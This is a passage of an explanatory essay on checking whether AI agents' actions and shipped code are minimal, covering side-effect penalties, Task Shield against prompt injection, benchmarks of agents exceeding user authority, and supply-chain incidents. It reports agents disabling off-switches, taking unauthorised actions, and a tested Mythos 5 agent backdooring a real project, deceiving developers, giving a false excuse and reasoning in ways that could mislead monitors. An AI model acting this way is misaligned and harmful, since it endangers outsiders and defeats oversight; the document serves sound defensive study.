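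The procedure can miss redundant actions because it never rechecks an action, even if later removals have made that action redundant. The result can also depend on which action the procedure checks first, as it can when two units of code do the same job.

Finding the valid plan with the fewest steps that can be made by deleting steps from an existing plan is *NP-hard*. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem quickly, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Suppose each step of a plan updates several files, and the goal is to have every file up to date. Someone who deletes steps one at a time may end up with five steps that are all needed, even though three of the deleted steps would have updated every file. Choosing the fewest steps that update every file is itself a well-known NP-hard problem.

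Checking whether a single action or a pair of neighbouring ones is needless is much easier. *ACPBench* (2024), which tests how well language models reason about plans, asks about needless actions only in these cases. It also notes that an optimal plan contains no needless actions, though such a plan may still be unsafe.

### A plan with an unrequested copy

Suppose a user asks an agent to send Maria the quarter's sales total, and the agent proposes five steps:

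| Step | What it needs | What it makes true |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Open the sales file | Nothing | The figures are open |
| 2. Copy the file to another drive | The figures are open | A second copy exists |
| 3. Add up the quarter's sales | The figures are open | The total is known |
| 4. Write a message with the total | The total is known | A draft is ready |
| 5. Send the draft to Maria | A draft is ready | Maria has the total |

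The stated goal is for Maria to have the total. Without step 1, none of the other steps can run, so action elimination puts it back. Without step 2, the copy, the other four steps still run and Maria still gets the total, so action elimination leaves it out. Steps 3, 4 and 5 are each needed.

Suppose the user also wanted a backup but didn't mention it. Step 2 would become necessary if "a second copy exists" were added to the goal. The procedure can't detect this omission because it checks steps only against the stated goal.

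A loosely worded goal can make the procedure keep a step it should remove. If the goal only required a second copy of the file, and step 2 copied the file to a stranger's account, the procedure would keep that step because it meets the goal. The goal would have to name the backup drive to rule that step out.

Action elimination can also delete precautions. An agent might confirm Maria's address with the user before sending the message. If sending doesn't formally require that confirmation, action elimination deletes the step, much as a removal test deletes a protective check that no test covers.

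### Penalties for side effects

Action elimination tests whether each step contributes to the goal. In the late 2010s, reinforcement learning researchers tried penalizing an agent for changes to its surroundings that the task did not call for. Unlike a test for needless steps, this *side-effect penalty* can also apply to a step that the plan needs.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract the penalty from the agent's reward at every step:

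reward for the task − β × d(s; s′).

Here *s* is the situation after the agent's action, *s′* is a baseline for comparison, *d* measures how far *s* departs from it, and β sets the weight of the penalty. An agent crossing a room should walk around a vase if the detour adds only a little time. But an agent making an omelette has to break eggs, so the reward for the omelette must outweigh the penalty for breaking them.

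The choice of baseline matters a great deal. If the baseline is the starting situation, the agent has a reason to prevent changes that other people make. In one simulated restaurant, agents with this baseline took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt before a customer could eat it.

A *do-nothing baseline* compares the current situation with what would have happened if the agent had never acted. This removes the agent's reason to interfere with the customer but gives it a reason to undo its own work. An agent that earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt then put the vase back, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing.

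*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced a baseline that compares each action with doing nothing at that step alone. The agent receives one penalty for moving a vase and gains nothing by putting it back. The comparison must also include future effects, since a vase placed on a conveyor belt may not break until several steps later.

*Relative reachability*, the measure that Krakovna and colleagues propose, charges the agent for situations that it makes harder to reach:

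d(s; s′) = (1/N) × Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0).

*N* is the number of possible situations, and R(s; x) is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how easily the agent can get from *s* to situation *x*. If there are ten situations and doing nothing would leave all of them fully reachable, an action that makes three of them unreachable has a penalty of 3/10. An older measure depended only on whether the agent could return to the baseline, so it gave the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred.

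*Attainable utility preservation*, Turner and colleagues' method, gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals besides its real task and measures how much an action changes its ability to achieve them. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most reward the agent could expect under auxiliary goal *i* after taking action *a* in situation *s*, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. Then

penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

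and the agent receives

R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅),

where *R* is the reward for the real task and λ sets how cautious the agent is. Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, each worth 10 if the agent does nothing. An action that changes their values to 4 and 12 has a penalty of 6 + 2 = 8. Dividing by 20 gives 0.4, so with λ at 0.67, the researchers' default, the action costs the agent about 0.27.

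The second goal adds to the penalty even though the agent became better at it. Turner and colleagues chose this deliberately. An agent that disables its off switch keeps its ability to pursue almost any goal, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it from doing so. Relative reachability in the form above penalises only losses.

### What happened in the gridworlds

Both groups tested their methods in *gridworlds*, simple simulated worlds made of squares. Turner and colleagues used five, each with one undesirable behaviour: pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling the agent's off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt, or stopping a pallet that was on its way to someone.

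| Agent | Worlds in which it failed |
|---|---|
| No penalty | Crate, person, off-switch |
| Relative reachability, with the baseline of never having acted | Off-switch, vase |
| Attainable utility, with the starting situation as baseline | Off-switch, pallet |
| Attainable utility, with the baseline of never having acted | Vase |
| Attainable utility, penalising losses only | Off-switch |
| Attainable utility, full version | None |

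The full version used the stepwise baseline and planned ahead with a perfect model of the world. A version that learned by trial and error without the model still disabled the off-switch. The auxiliary goals could be random, and as few as five made the agent cautious. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it used the same baseline and penalized gains, so the table is stronger evidence about these design choices than about which measure is better.

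Neither method is easy to apply to an agent that handles email and files. Exact relative reachability requires comparing every pair of possible situations, and an ordinary mailbox has far too many to list. Doing nothing also isn't always a harmless baseline. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing would cause a crash. The agent then gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee would have spilled in the crash anyway.

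These methods are now mainly of historical interest, but *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the attainable-utility penalty to language-model agents. It replaces the penalty's value calculations with scores from other models or simple rules, and reports fewer violations.

The idea behind relative reachability still helps with the unrequested copy. A version that ignores delays would not penalize a copy on the user's own drive, because the agent can delete it. It would penalize a copy in a stranger's account, which nobody can recall, provided that the description of the world records what the stranger has. Action elimination treats the two copies alike. The message to Maria can't be recalled either, so too heavy a relative reachability penalty would stop the agent from sending it, which is the one thing the user asked for.

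### When the shortest plan is the most dangerous

In one of Krakovna and colleagues' gridworlds, a box blocks the agent's way to its goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where nobody can get it out. A slightly longer route pushes it sideways and leaves it movable. The agent loses a point for every move, so without a side-effect penalty it learned the shorter route. Penalties based on relative reachability and attainable utility both led it to take the longer one.

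No action in the shortest route is redundant, so action elimination would approve the damage. Something similar can happen in an office. Suppose a user asks an agent to let a colleague read one report, and the agent considers three plans:

| Plan | Steps | Side effect | New capability for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the whole folder public | 1 | Anyone can read every file in it | None |
| Find the colleague's account and share the report | 2 | The colleague can read the report | None |
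| Create a permanent access key, then find the account and share the report | 3 | The colleague can read the report | It can return to the files later |

The first plan is the shortest, with one necessary step, but it exposes the most. Action elimination finds a needless step only in the third plan, which is dangerous because of what the agent could do afterwards. Counting steps, measuring side effects and measuring new capabilities would therefore each favour a different set of plans.

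Agents have made both kinds of mistake in tests. In the simulated workspaces of *ClawsBench* (2026), some agents shared entire folders without looking at the contents. When a user asked for a one-time cleanup of a mailbox, Claude Opus 4.6 created at least 23 permanent filters, which would keep acting on new messages after the agent had finished.

### Checking each action against the request

A removal test deletes part of a program and reruns it to see whether that part was needed. This doesn't work for an agent's plan when the actions can't be undone, such as sending an email. Testing the plan without running it would require the preconditions and effects of every action the agent might take, and nobody has listed these. Most current checks therefore have a language model judge whether an action fits the request before the action runs.

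Jia, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *The Task Shield*, built such a check against prompt injection. It works in three stages:

1. A language model extracts the user's tasks from the conversation.
2. It extracts every later instruction, including those in the agent's plans, its tool calls and the text that tools return. It scores how much each instruction contributes to each of the user's tasks, from 0 to 1.
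3. If an instruction's scores add up to 0, the system sends the agent a warning and a reminder of the user's tasks. It also blocks any tool call with that score.

The researchers tested Task Shield and several other defences on AgentDojo, the collection of agent tasks that Shi and colleagues also used for Progent. The table shows the results for GPT-4o under the strongest of three attacks:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without an attack |
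|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 50.1% | 69.1% |
| Task Shield | 2.1% | 69.8% | 73.2% |
| Choosing the agent's tools in advance | 6.8% | 56.3% | 72.2% |
| Repeating the user's request | 27.8% | 67.3% | 84.5% |
| A detector for injected instructions | 8.0% | 21.1% | 41.2% |

Task Shield stopped nearly all the attacks without reducing the number of completed tasks. The detector also stopped most attacks, but the agent completed far fewer tasks with it. Repeating the request gave the best results when there was no attack, but much weaker protection. Jia and colleagues ran each task once and used only OpenAI models. They warn that an attacker who knows about the check may be able to mislead the scoring model.

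Requiring an action to contribute to a task is much weaker than requiring it to be necessary. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks the agent to share a project budget, and searching recent files gets a medium score because it might help. A relevant but needless action would pass the same way. If the user asks the agent to complete a to-do list, an attacker who can edit the list might also add an item that appears to serve the request.

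The check should work better on actions unrelated to the task, such as the extra commands that poisoned agents ran in *Kerkoporta*, but the Task Shield tests didn't use a poisoned model. Jia and colleagues used the same model as both agent and checker, which would be risky with a backdoored model because the trigger might affect its judgement as well as its actions.

### Filtering relevant but unneeded actions

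A stricter standard would allow only the smallest set of tool calls that can satisfy the request. *OverAct* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measures how far agents exceed that set in areas such as banking and healthcare. If a user asks for an account balance, for example, one call to a balance tool is enough. An agent that also fetches the transaction history has looked at private data unnecessarily.

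The researchers wrote 720 requests and identified the smallest sufficient set of tools for each. All seven models they tested called more tools than necessary, averaging from 1.18 times the minimum for DeepSeek-v3 to 2.39 times for DeepSeek-v4-Pro. Wording made the largest difference. The models stayed close to the minimum when requests were precise, but called about 2.7 times as many tools as necessary when requests for the same information were vague.

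Zhang, Wan and colleagues offer a simple explanation. Suppose a model estimates the probability that the user needs a certain tool call. It minimises its expected cost by making the call whenever that probability exceeds

cost of an unneeded call / (cost of a missed call + cost of an unneeded call).

If missing a needed call is nine times as bad as making an unneeded one, the model should make any call that has more than a 1/10 chance of being needed, so it makes many calls that are probably unnecessary. The researchers present this as an interpretation of the results and don't claim that models make this calculation.

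They also tested a filter called SelfAudit, which works like the self-audit of patches described earlier but on planned tool calls. Four models tried it, and parts of it, on the less precise requests:

| Method | Tools called, relative to the minimum | Share of needed tools called |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 2.28 | 0.94 |
| Justify each call | 2.42 | 0.96 |
| Filter calls without justifying them first | 1.74 | 0.91 |
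| Justify, then filter | 1.68 | 0.89 |

Asking only for justifications made the agents call more tools, perhaps because they could find a reason for almost any call. Most of the improvement came from telling them to remove calls. The full method cut the excess calls roughly in half, but the agents also left out more of the tools they needed. The last column doesn't show whether the agents completed the task, since an agent can call the right tool and still misuse the result.

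Extra calls can be welcome. People who judged 340 of the extra calls considered 71% unwanted, 17% neutral and 12% wanted. They wanted none of the calls made for precise requests and 16% of those made for vague ones. An automatic filter would delete the wanted calls too, just as action elimination deletes a backup that the user wanted but didn't mention.

The agents averaged about 0.7 extra calls per request. If one request in 10,000 led to a malicious call, and a check flagged every unneeded call, a reviewer would see about 7,000 non-malicious calls flagged for each malicious one. That ratio is slightly worse than the estimate for code patches. The figure depends heavily on how requests are worded, because a third of the test requests were deliberately vague.

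### How often agents exceed their authority

Checking a bank account unnecessarily is a fairly mild example of an unneeded step. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents take actions the user has not authorised. In one example, a user asks which emails she could archive or delete, and the agent archives and deletes some itself. She loses nothing important, but she had asked only for suggestions.

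The researchers developed 286 tasks from 44 documented cases of such behaviour. Four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, attempted each task in three agent systems and at two levels of reasoning effort, making 6,864 runs. Three of the models completed about 95% of their tasks, and Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 83%. In 19.2% of all runs, the agent took an action that the researchers had defined in advance as unauthorised. The rate was 19.1% among completed runs, so completing a task did not indicate that the agent had stayed within its limits.

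Overall, agents exceeded the user's authority about as often at low reasoning effort (19.3% of runs) as at high effort (19.1%). The source of the pressure mattered more. In 87 pairs of similar tasks, agents overstepped in 17.6% of runs when an attacker had planted instructions and in 23.5% when the pressure was innocent. A defence like Task Shield, which researchers have evaluated against planted instructions, may therefore do less to prevent overstepping under innocent pressure, the more frequent failure in these tests.

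Each of the 648 tasks in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) has a permitted route that is sufficient but takes some effort, and at least one attractive shortcut that the agent isn't authorised to use. In one example, an agent that only has to draft a follow-up email searches a manager's mailbox to improve the draft. The search contributes to the task, so a check that only tests for relevance might allow it.

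The table shows five of the 13 models:

| Model | Tasks completed | Runs with an unauthorised action | Tasks completed without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 57.1% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 91.9% | 43.4% | 52.7% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 82.5% | 23.6% | 62.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 62.7% | 16.8% | 53.3% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 26.9% | 2.9% | 25.1% |

Models that completed more tasks generally took unauthorised actions more often. Llama-4-Maverick, for example, seldom took such actions but also seldom completed a task. Most of the tasks did not require them, since for 86% of the analysed tasks, at least one run across eight models succeeded without an unauthorised action. However, when people examined 20 of the tasks, they judged the permitted route workable in only 70% of them.

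Zhang, Li and colleagues found no relationship between task completion and overstepping across their 24 combinations of model, effort and agent system. This is compatible with Cao and colleagues' result, because most of the models Zhang, Li and colleagues tested completed nearly every task, whereas Cao and colleagues included models that often failed to act at all. Both groups chose situations that invite overstepping, so neither 19% nor 57% is an estimate of how often agents overstep in everyday use.

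In Zhang, Li and colleagues' tests, agents overstepped in 14.0% of runs where they consulted the user before finishing and 21.6% of runs where they did not. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for the model, agent system, reasoning effort and subject area. Consulting the user may still not be the cause, because an agent that notices a limit may be more likely both to ask about it and to respect it. The user in these tests was a language model that always replied.

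In the *OverAct* tests, prompting agents to ask for clarification cut their tool calls to 1.09 times the minimum. The share of needed tools they called fell to 0.74, but the scoring exaggerates this loss because a question counted as a failure to call any tool and agents never received an answer. An agent that gets an answer can learn things that no analysis of its plan would reveal, such as whether a user who asked for a sales total also wanted a backup.

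## Real incidents in which something extra was shipped or proposed

The agents in those tests exceeded their authority in simulated workspaces, but in July 2026, agents under test at the UK's AISI did so on the live internet. One of them sent a stranger's software project a working bug fix with malware attached. The fix did not need the malware, so this case fits the argument for minimality better than most real cases do.

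### The July 2026 incident

In the evaluation, seven models made 122 runs on two *cyber ranges*, simulated company networks where an agent has to complete a task such as finding protected data. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 made 43 of the runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made 35. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, mostly in one long sequence by a single agent, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

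After failing to solve the challenge as intended, the Mythos 5 agent searched the internet for anything connected with it. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026), a keyword led it to one developer's project, and then to a second developer whose email domain also appeared in the range's network records. The agent concluded that a machine in the range downloaded the second developer's software, so a backdoor in that software would give it control of the machine. The reasoning was wrong at every step, and neither developer was connected with AISI.

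The agent then sent one of the projects a pull request that paired the bug fix with a *dropper*, a program that installs malware. If the maintainer had merged it, the dropper would have compromised anyone who worked on the code or later downloaded the finished program. The agent kept trying for 34 hours. It also sent deceptive emails to both developers and wrote a bug report with instructions aimed at the maintainer's AI coding assistant.

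SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* recounts how a student at the University of Texas at Dallas publicly warned that the pull request contained malware. Two accounts run by the agent argued with him, and he began to doubt his conclusion. He then ran the code in an isolated environment, used Claude to help evaluate it, and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer closed the pull request for security reasons.

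AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, and it attaches several caveats to the incident:

- It had deliberately given the agents open internet access.
- It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous behaviour. The public does not get the models in this form.
- In some runs, the agents had the wrong instructions. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, reports that these ruled out the intended route, which made an honest solution very difficult or impossible.
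- Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people or not to use the internet in this way.

Agents also overstepped in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the task, so the wrong instructions don't fully explain the behaviour. AISI can't say how likely such behaviour is in other settings, or to what extent the agent believed it was still in a test.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, which leaves one of 35 runs for GPT-5.6 Sol. This difference also needs to be interpreted with care because, as The Hacker News points out, AISI's report does not establish that the two models worked under the same conditions.

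AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the first of these actions, and stopped the runs within an hour. AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

### Whether a minimality check would have caught it

The maintainer would compare the pull request with the existing project plus the bug fix, and by that standard the dropper was extra. A removal test should flag it if the dropper and the fix were in separate units and the project had a test for the bug, because the bug would stay fixed after the dropper was removed. Nobody has published a removal test of this pull request.

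The student identified the code as malware, which a removal test can't do. When he objected, the agent claimed that the malicious code was an accidental leftover from private testing, which is believable because coding agents do leave abandoned edits in their patches. Under a minimality rule, a maintainer accepts only what the fix needs, and so could have had the code removed without deciding whether the excuse was true or whose review to trust. The rule would have to apply to every revision, since the agent replaced its payload twice after people objected.

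A self-audit by the agent would probably have been much less useful, because the dropper served the agent's own task and the agent could truthfully have justified it.

A later AISI study suggests that such justifications may also be unreliable. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted the agent in a simulation just before it submitted the malicious code. They added up to 16 pieces of information to its notes, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. With all 16 added, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the notes also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in three of 25.

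The researchers also asked Mythos 5 directly about the same situations. With about four additions, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. Asking about an action separately can therefore reveal a problem that the model disregards while working. However, when asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for answering no. The most common was that the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, though many human developers' projects have one. The researchers found 15 kinds of invalid reasoning, all favouring the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

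This bias could mislead a check that accepts the agent's own explanation of an extra step. Järviniemi and colleagues cite a similar incident that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed, because the model's reasoning made the behaviour look justified.

*When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes another incident disclosed in July. Mythos 5 was working on a fictional exercise whose setup instructions named a Python package that didn't exist. The model created the package, added code that stole credentials, and published it on PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it in the hour or so before PyPI's defences removed it.

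There was no earlier release or legitimate project source to compare this package with. A check on the agent's plan would have had a better chance of catching it, because the check could have flagged public release as unnecessary for an exercise on a closed network. However, the package did serve the exercise as the agent understood it.

### When users receive something other than the reviewed source

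The student and the maintainer could stop the dropper because it was in the code they were reading. In other cases, the extra content was in the files users installed but not in the source reviewers saw.

The best-known example is xz Utils, a set of compression tools included in most Linux systems. In March 2024, the software engineer Andres Freund noticed that remote logins on a test machine took about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to a backdoor in versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1. A maintainer who had contributed to the project for about two years had released both versions. The backdoor let the holder of a secret key run commands on affected machines. It had reached several test versions of Linux, but not the stable versions that most servers use.

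The published archives contained an extra build script that was missing from the public repository. The script activated other parts of the backdoor, which were in the repository. Comparing the two would have revealed the script, but such archives normally contain many generated files that the repository lacks, so someone would have had to pick out one malicious difference among many harmless ones. The backdoor was discovered through a side effect on a running machine, not through a check of the code.

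The baseline for comparison was clearer in October 2026, when attackers compromised the extension marketplace of Cursor, a code editor with AI features. The marketplace then supplied a tampered version of Anthropic's Claude Code extension. The Hacker News' *Official Claude Code Extension on Cursor Marketplace Trojanized with Persistent SSH Backdoor* (2026) reports that the tampered version had 66 extra lines before the legitimate code. These lines sent out details of the user's machine and were meant to give the attacker remote access. Hall's *Official Claude Code Extension Compromise* (2026) notes that the rest of the file looked like the standard extension.

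A line-by-line comparison with a copy from Anthropic would have exposed the addition immediately. Outside security researchers discovered the tampering, and Cursor removed the extension after about 11 hours. By then, up to 5,000 users had installed it. The extension lacked administrator rights on most Macs and Windows machines, so the remote login failed there, which reduced the damage.

*Plugin4Shell*, which the security company AIR Security disclosed in September 2026, was a weakness in how AI coding agents install plugins. Marketplaces for these agents can tie a plugin to one reviewed version by recording its *hash*, a short fingerprint computed from the contents. Trent explains that Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI requested the version with the recorded hash but never checked that they had received it. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could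 therefore supply different code while the agent reported that it had installed the reviewed version.

Claude Code and Codex also updated plugins automatically, so an attacker could replace a harmless plugin without any action by the user. Anthropic and OpenAI fixed their tools. Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot by the time of the disclosure, and Google retired Gemini CLI instead of repairing it. The researchers had built working demonstrations, so Plugin4Shell is evidence that a simple check was missing, not that real users were attacked. The check would have computed the hash of the files that arrived and compared it with the recorded one.

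### Comparing a package with its source

All three cases call for a different kind of minimality check. Instead of asking whether the task needs a line, the check asks whether the line came from the source that people reviewed:

extra content = content of the package − content of the reviewed source.

This doesn't depend on a test suite, so it avoids the main weakness of removal tests. It would flag a single changed digit in a necessary line as readily as 66 new lines.

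Vu, Massacci and colleagues built such a tool for Python, called LastPyMile, in 2021. It compares the files in a package with the project's repository, including earlier versions, and checks files that have no exact match line by line. A malware scanner then has to examine only the lines that never appeared in the repository. Vu and colleagues report that this reduced the scanner's alerts to a number a person could check. The comparison doesn't separate malicious lines from harmless ones that a packaging tool added, so the scanner or a reader still has to recognise the harm.

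Line-by-line comparison works badly for programs that developers distribute as machine code, which looks nothing like the source. *Reproducible builds* solve this by making the translation exactly repeatable:

1. The developers remove everything that varies between builds, such as the date and time that many tools write into their output.
2. Independent parties build the program from the same source with the same tools.
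3. They compare their results with the published file, bit by bit.

If all the files are identical, an attacker could have added something during the build only by compromising every party's build in the same way. A mismatch is harder to interpret. In *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2025) rebuilt about 710,000 packages from the Nix software collection, taken from different dates between 2017 and 2023. Depending on the date, 69 to 91% of the packages were identical to the originals. Embedded build dates caused about 15% of the mismatches.

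If one package in 10,000 carries a payload and 9% of clean packages don't match, a reviewer would face about 900 false alarms for each payload. Compared roughly with the earlier estimates, that is far fewer than the 5,900 for the removal test, but more than for comparing broad permissions between two versions. Reviewers would face far fewer false alarms if they looked only at packages whose earlier versions had always matched.

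A reproducible build also preserves whatever is in its source. Anyone who rebuilt xz Utils from the published archive would have reproduced the backdoor, and the builds would have matched perfectly. To find a mismatch, they would have had to rebuild from the public repository, which lacked the script.

*Signed build records* address this gap. A build service signs a statement that a file with a given hash came from a specific version of a repository, and the installer checks the statement before accepting the file. The comparison is exact, so an unchanged file with a valid record raises no false alarm. However, refusing packages that have no record would block a great deal of legitimate software.

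The next table lists how each check would have performed in the three cases, as inferred from their descriptions. Nobody ran these checks at the time.

| Check | xz Utils | Claude Code extension | Plugin4Shell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the package with the publisher's current source | Alarm, among many harmless differences | Alarm | No alarm, since the attacker controls the source |
| Check the publisher's signature | No alarm, since a maintainer made the release | Alarm | No alarm if the attacker can sign as the publisher |
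| Require a signed record of a build from the repository | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm only if the installer also requires the reviewed version |
| Compare with the hash of a reviewed copy | Alarm only if somebody had reviewed a clean archive | Alarm | Alarm |

The tampered extension is the easiest case because the attacker had broken into the marketplace but could not publish as Anthropic. The attacker behind xz Utils was a legitimate maintainer and could have put the script in the repository too. The package would then have matched the source, and somebody would have had to notice the script during ordinary review.

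### A repository with nothing to find

In a 2026 demonstration by 0DIN, Mozilla's programme for finding security flaws in AI systems, a repository contained no malicious code, yet working with it could expose Claude Code to prompt injection. The checks described above all assume that the harmful content is in the files, which was not the case here. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) lists stolen credentials and a *reverse shell*, a connection through which an outsider can control the machine, among the risks.

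Such a repository contains no malicious unit for a removal test to remove, and a comparison with the reviewed source shows an exact match. As with the extra commands in *Kerkoporta*, only checking the agent's actions or limiting its permissions could stop the harm.

Trent describes a real intrusion from September 2026 that also worked through an agent's behaviour. An attacker took over a running session of an AI coding assistant at a software company, and the assistant recommended a malicious Python package. Once installed, the package stole credentials and source code. The attacker then released a self-spreading program that reached about 100 of the company's internal repositories.

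The extra content here was a dependency, and the baseline was the set of packages the project already used. A minimality check could have tested whether the task needed a new package, but it would have had to run before installation, because the package could already have caused damage by the time the dependency appeared in a diff for review.

### What incident records leave out

In each of these attacks with malicious files, the payload was extra content that somebody could in principle have separated from the legitimate code. The record is biased towards such cases, so it gives only limited support to the premise that payloads are unneeded. A dropper attached to a bug fix is plainly malicious once somebody reads it, whereas a wrong digit in a necessary line looks like an ordinary mistake and may never be recorded as an attack, even if somebody corrects it. Backdoors that nobody has noticed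 are missing altogether. The xz Utils backdoor was nearly one of them, and Freund found it because he noticed a half-second delay.

Organisations can miss incidents when they search their own records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests, which found three incidents where Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The search had overlooked a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in those transcripts in August while preparing material for the evaluator METR. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found the same four incidents and no others as severe. AISI has begun to search about 40,000 past test runs for similar behaviour, according to The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real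 developers*.

Incident records also don't show how many times something similar could have happened. Nobody knows how many pull requests AI agents sent to public projects in July 2026, so one malicious pull request doesn't give a rate. Dividing four incidents by 481 million transcripts doesn't give a useful rate either, because the first stage of Anthropic's search flagged only 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access.

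Simulations can supply the missing number, at least for artificial situations. Järviniemi and colleagues placed eight models in 100 invented cybersecurity challenges, each with a permitted target and notes about earlier failed attempts. They then counted how often a model tried to deliver a malicious payload to an outsider, such as the maintainer of a public project:

| Model | Runs | Runs with an attempted delivery |
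|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

The incident was therefore not a fluke, but these percentages are weak evidence of how the models behave in ordinary coding work. The researchers built the scenarios to resemble the incident and switched off the cyber classifiers. In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning described its tool results as fabricated, so it might act differently in a real environment. Anthropic's newer models more often suspected a test of their alignment, which could explain some or all of their improvement. GPT-5.5's rate was zero, but its reasoning for holding back mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might go further where an attack is easier.

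*Skills* are add-ons that anyone can publish, containing instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular kind of work. Trent cites an analysis of nearly 100,000 public skills that confirmed 157 as malicious, or about one in 630. If AI-written patches carried payloads that often and the removal test caught them all, its 0.59 innocent flags per patch would amount to about 370 for each payload. But the rate for patches that a company's own agents write could be very different, because attackers publish skills deliberately and can publish many at once. A single attacker was responsible for more than half of the confirmed cases.
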